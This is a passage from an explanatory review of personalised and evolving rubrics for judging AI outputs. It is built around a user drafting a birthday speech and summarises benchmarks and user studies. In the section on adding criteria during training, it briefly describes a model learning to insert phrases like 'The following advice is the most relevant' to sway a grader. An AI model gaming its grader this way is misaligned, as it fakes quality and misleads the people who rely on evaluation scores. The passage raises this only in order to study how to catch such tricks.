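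A disagreement between a checklist and a person's choice therefore doesn't prove the checklist is wrong. The criterion deserves more weight if Ines asked the assistant to question her decisions about her family than if a stranger thought she ought to consider her brother. Asking her again after the dinner would help settle the disagreement, although by then her brother will know she didn't invite him.

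## Tests of checklists that are personal or revised over time

If a standard checklist misses what Ines wants, a developer could write one just for her, ask her questions before drafting anything, or revise the list once there are drafts to read. Researchers have tested versions of all three approaches, but rarely with people who had a real request and judged the results themselves.

### How far individuals differ from the average

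Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each ranking with the one based on everybody's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo, a rating system that adjusts scores after every vote, and 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all of a person's votes at once. Under Bradley-Terry, 57% of people had a correlation below 0.1.

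Gârbacea and colleagues go too far in concluding that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for choosing a model. Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 comes from the calculation, not from anyone's taste. The average person asked 59 questions, so each model appeared only about six times per person. A model that would win 60% of its comparisons in the long run has a 46% chance of winning no more than three out of six. Even people with identical tastes would therefore get quite different rankings. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

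The topics and style of people's questions probably predict some of the differences between their rankings. The researchers' Elo predictions, which used this information, had 35% less error than predictions that gave everyone the average ranking. But they tested this on only 18 people, and chose the predictor design that did best on those same 18.

### A checklist learned from a person's own writing

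PARL, the method in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, builds a checklist without asking the person anything.

1. An AI model reads a sample of the person's texts and proposes criteria, each about one habit of style, structure or content.
2. A grader checks every criterion against every text in the sample. At the strictest setting, a single failure is enough to discard a criterion.
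3. In training, the model that writes the criteria earns more reward when another text by the same person scores higher on them than AI imitations do.

The researchers tested the lists on new texts. This is how often a text met every criterion on its list:

| Text | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the person | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Best AI imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
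| AI text written without the person's history | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The lists easily distinguish a person's writing from ordinary AI writing, but barely from a good imitation. Training still helped. Before training, the same small model's lists did not favour people's own texts over the best imitation, and the model produced no usable list for half of the Amazon reviewers.

An AI judge that read the same history and gave one overall score did reasonably well on the reviews. On Reddit posts, it rated some generic texts above the person's own, and its scores for headlines showed no clear pattern. The researchers had trained the checklist writer for this task but not the judge, so the checklists' better results may not show that checklists work better than holistic judgement.

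A more basic problem is that PARL learns what people write, which may not be what they would choose. If Ines opens most of her emails with an apology, the list could reward a speech that does the same. The second step also removes anything she wants only sometimes, such as jokes in informal texts. But PARL can also find habits she has never noticed, and some of these may be part of what she means by "more me".

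### Guessing at a person's needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise an answer that suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person and paired with a list of about five of that person's needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these needs and another that deliberately did not. A reward model was right if it scored the first answer higher. The best model was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic.

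Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation, but in the main test the models were given neither the list of needs nor the person's history, so they had no information about Ines from which to predict her needs. Their being right three times out of four suggests that many of the listed needs are things most people would want. Human annotators also rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0, which gave the models another basis for choosing correctly.

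Giving the reward models a person's raw history made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely needs, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. A checklist can therefore convey personal information usefully, even if its contents are guesses.

### Asking before answering

In the benchmark *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), an AI model has to learn a user's preferences by asking questions. AI models invented 100 people and decided how each would want a given problem explained, for example in plain language or with reassurance. Each preference had a weight, and AI models also wrote the rubrics for scoring the answers. The 21 models tested had up to five turns to ask questions of a simulated user, who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing.

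The benchmark measures how much of the possible improvement a model achieves by asking:

$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score after asking} - \text{generic score}}{\text{score with full profile} - \text{generic score}}$$

If a generic answer scores 3, an answer written with the full profile scores 4, and an answer written after a few questions scores 3.2, the gain is 20. Across 210 combinations of model and task, the highest gain was 40.3. In 61 combinations (29%), the gain was negative, meaning the answers suited the person less well than generic ones.

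The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But forcing them to ask more improved their answers on social questions and worsened them on maths and science. Considering personal preferences also made the models worse at solving the problem itself. They answered 65.2% of problems correctly without any personal information, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

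The conditions were also favorable, because the simulated people had settled preferences, could put all of them into words and never changed their minds. Ines could answer a question about her family this way, but not one about what makes a draft sound like her.

### When the list defines the right answer

The tests by Ma and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both define a good answer as one that meets the person's listed needs, so neither can detect a want that is missing from the list.

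In a hypothetical benchmark for Ines's speech, her listed needs are a specific story, thanks to the guests and a length of under two minutes. Researchers create ten pairs of drafts. In each pair, only one draft meets all three needs, and they label it correct. In three of the pairs, the "correct" draft dwells on her parents' marriage, so Ines would pick the other one.

| Method of choosing | Matches the benchmark's labels | Matches Ines's choices |
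|---|---|---|
| Follow the list | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Choose as Ines would | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The benchmark gives the list a perfect score and gives a lower score to the method that best predicts what she wants. The list would still get ten out of ten if she disliked the "correct" draft in nine of the ten pairs.

Human checks don't necessarily reveal what a checklist leaves out. The annotators for *Personalized RewardBench* confirmed that the chosen answers met the listed needs far better than the rejected ones (about 4.9 against 1.5 out of 5), but they hadn't asked the questions themselves and could not know which needs the askers had left out. The researchers also tested whether reward models that did well on the benchmark led to better answers, but the judge of those answers used the same lists.

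Such benchmarks can still reveal failures. If a model can't serve a simulated person whose preferences are all on a list, it is unlikely to do better with a real person who can't describe their own. The negative gains in *PrefDisco* are therefore more informative than a high score would have been. PARL avoids this circularity by testing its lists on texts that people wrote, although those texts are an imperfect guide to what their writers would choose.

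### Criteria that change after people see outputs

Software customers often correct their requirements when they try a prototype. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, first reported that people evaluating AI outputs revise their criteria in the same way, and named this criteria drift. Nine professionals who build products with language models tried a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects automatic checks that agree with those marks. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, extracting names, such as company names, from 100 tweets.

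Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output containing a word that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the words were proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether "Nike" should count if the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, so the marks were not an entirely reliable record of what people liked.

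Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. But the study had only nine participants, and people may start with more of their criteria undecided when the task isn't their own. The two participants who changed "all" to "most" may have discovered that they didn't mind an occasional mistake, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could do.

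In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for AI answers before and after reading three answers to each request. Some of the later criteria corrected faults in the answers. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer had recommended it. Other criteria repeated something an answer had done. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say "right away" whether a product is ideal.

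Before seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about being easy to understand; afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Their average number of criteria about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The later count includes only new or revised criteria, so the dietitians may still have wanted follow-up questions, but Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the answers narrowed people's attention. Dietitians, teachers, ordinary users and AI models all shifted their criteria towards features present in the answers.

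Everyone in the study read the same answers, so it doesn't show whether people discovered criteria they already held or anchored on what they read. Researchers could show some people draft speeches that end with a toast and others drafts that end on a quiet line. If each group then asked for the ending it had read, the drafts would be shaping the criteria. Criteria formed that way could still be useful to Ines, but she should see both endings before a chatbot saves her preference as a rule.

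### Adding criteria during training

A checklist can also be revised without input from the user. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, update the checklist while a model is training on it. At each step, another AI model compares the trained model's answers with those of an earlier version of the model, and turns differences that the checklist doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. Eight comparisons produce about eight extra criteria for each question.

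Adding criteria during training can catch tricks that nobody foresaw. For example, a model may learn to write "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a grader that it is. Training on the growing checklists improved results by up to 8% over training on fixed ones. The improvement didn't come only from scoring well on the added criteria, because the tests included questions with human-written checklists that contained none of them, and GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

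Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which training would push the model if the reward were exactly what people want, and $g_{\text{list}}$ the direction in which the checklist pushes it. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{list}} \rVert \le S \sum_{i\,\text{missing}} |w_i|$$

where $S$ depends on the model and $w_i$ is the weight of a missing criterion. If Ines's list lacks one criterion worth four points and another worth two, adding the first cuts the upper limit on the error by two-thirds. The actual error may fall by less, or not at all. The formula also assumes that what she wants is a weighted sum and that the existing weights are right, and it doesn't count the harm from adding a criterion she doesn't care about.

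The method relies on an AI model to decide which differences matter. Its instructions also require every new criterion to come from one of the two answers. If neither draft of the speech mentions the forgotten passport, comparing them won't produce a criterion for that story, and Ines will have to supply the criterion herself.

### Human-written and model-written lists

For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote checklists for 1,147 requests without seeing any answers. AI judges then predicted which of two answers people had preferred. The preferences came from existing datasets, so the checklists did not determine which answer counted as correct and could have failed to predict it.

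| AI judge | No list | List the judge wrote | Human-written list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

As judges, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 27 points higher with human-written lists than with lists they wrote themselves. Writing more lists or revising them repeatedly hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human list.

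The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That explains how two of the judges could do worse than chance without a list.

The lists from five automatic methods contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of their own items matched nothing on the human lists. One request read "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human list required the answer to ask for the missing interest rate. The model's list checked the arithmetic, so an answer that made up a 3% rate passed. Most people would probably agree with the human list, though someone who only wanted a rough idea might prefer the estimate.

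These results also limit the conclusions that criteria drift supports. The annotators wrote their lists before seeing any answers, yet the lists predicted most preferences, so people can evidently foresee many of the requirements they share with others. However, two trained annotators worked on each list and a senior reviewer combined their versions, which is more effort than most users would put into a request such as a birthday speech. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that yes/no criteria may miss nuances in creative writing.

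### Weighting criteria by importance

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every criterion counts equally, and an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing.

Their method has an AI model judge which of two criteria matters more for the request, for every pair and in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, the more important criterion should get $\alpha$ times the weight of the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise the two should get equal weight. The method then uses the main eigenvector of the table of ratios to find the weights that best fit all the comparisons, and repeats the comparisons if they contradict each other too much. It beat equal weights and other weighting methods on six benchmarks, including *RubricBench*.

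The comparisons show which criterion matters more but not by how much. If the story matters more than each of three other criteria, and those three are equally important, its share of the total weight is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+3}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the story gets 40%. If Ines's ratings of actual speeches imply 70%, $\alpha$ would have to be 7. Developers set one value of $\alpha$ for all comparisons, although some people care mainly about one thing and others spread their attention evenly.

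The weights also depend only on the request and the list, so two people who type the same request get the same weights. Ines could make the comparisons herself, since four criteria need only six pairwise comparisons, but a list of 30 would need 435.

### Learning from choices, with or without a list

The main alternative is to learn directly from a person's choices. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tone and formatting, and how widely these preferences vary. They then simulated a system that picks the best of ten models' answers for each user.

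A system that considered only the request won 54% of the time against always using the single best model, and one that also knew the user's tastes won 65%. After 40 simulated choices between pairs of answers, a system could gain 58% of the extra benefit of knowing those tastes. Describing the tastes in the instructions to the usual model worked about as well as picking among ten answers (68% against 65% on the same requests), and combining the two won 77%.

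These gains are much larger than those Chen and colleagues found when they used PRISM participants' statements and past ratings to predict new ratings. One reason is that Fradkin and colleagues did not observe anyone choosing the personalised answers. They used the same statistical model to define the users' tastes and to pick the winning answer, so a want that wasn't among the model's measured features could not affect the result. The benchmarks are circular in a similar way, but with a list of needs instead of a list of features. Much of the benefit from the written descriptions also depended on one feature, whether an answer contained links.

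The system needed the finished answers to choose well. When it had to pick a model in advance, based on the request and 40 past choices, it won only 54% of the time, partly because the same model's answers vary so much from one attempt to the next. For Ines, several finished drafts are likely to be more useful than a prediction of which chatbot suits her.

A checklist and a holistic judgement can also work together. Training experiments had good results when the grader read the whole list and gave one overall score. But in *RubricBench*, judges sometimes noticed that an answer broke an essential requirement and chose it anyway because its explanation was better. It would be safer for Ines to start with a few firm criteria, rejecting drafts that get her father's name wrong or run to five minutes. She could then choose among the rest by reading them, so she would not need a criterion for sounding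 like herself.

Ines can read a list and correct it directly, which she cannot do with a model trained on her choices. If PARL had listed a preference for opening with an apology, based on her emails, she could delete that line. If a model had learned the same habit from her choices, she might have to reject many apologetic drafts before it changed. She could also object to a criterion someone else had added to the list, such as a rule that every speech must thank the guests.

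The professionals in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted this kind of control. They removed some suggested criteria, added their own, and asked to change how the tool checked them. They trusted an AI model's grading less than a short program's checks, because they could read and edit the program. Most criteria for a speech need an AI grader, so Ines could rewrite "no jokes about his age" and still not know whether the grader would count the remark about the car as one.

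Deleting a wrong criterion is also easier than noticing a missing one. Eight of the nine professionals were pleased with how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, but several found more to add once they began marking outputs.
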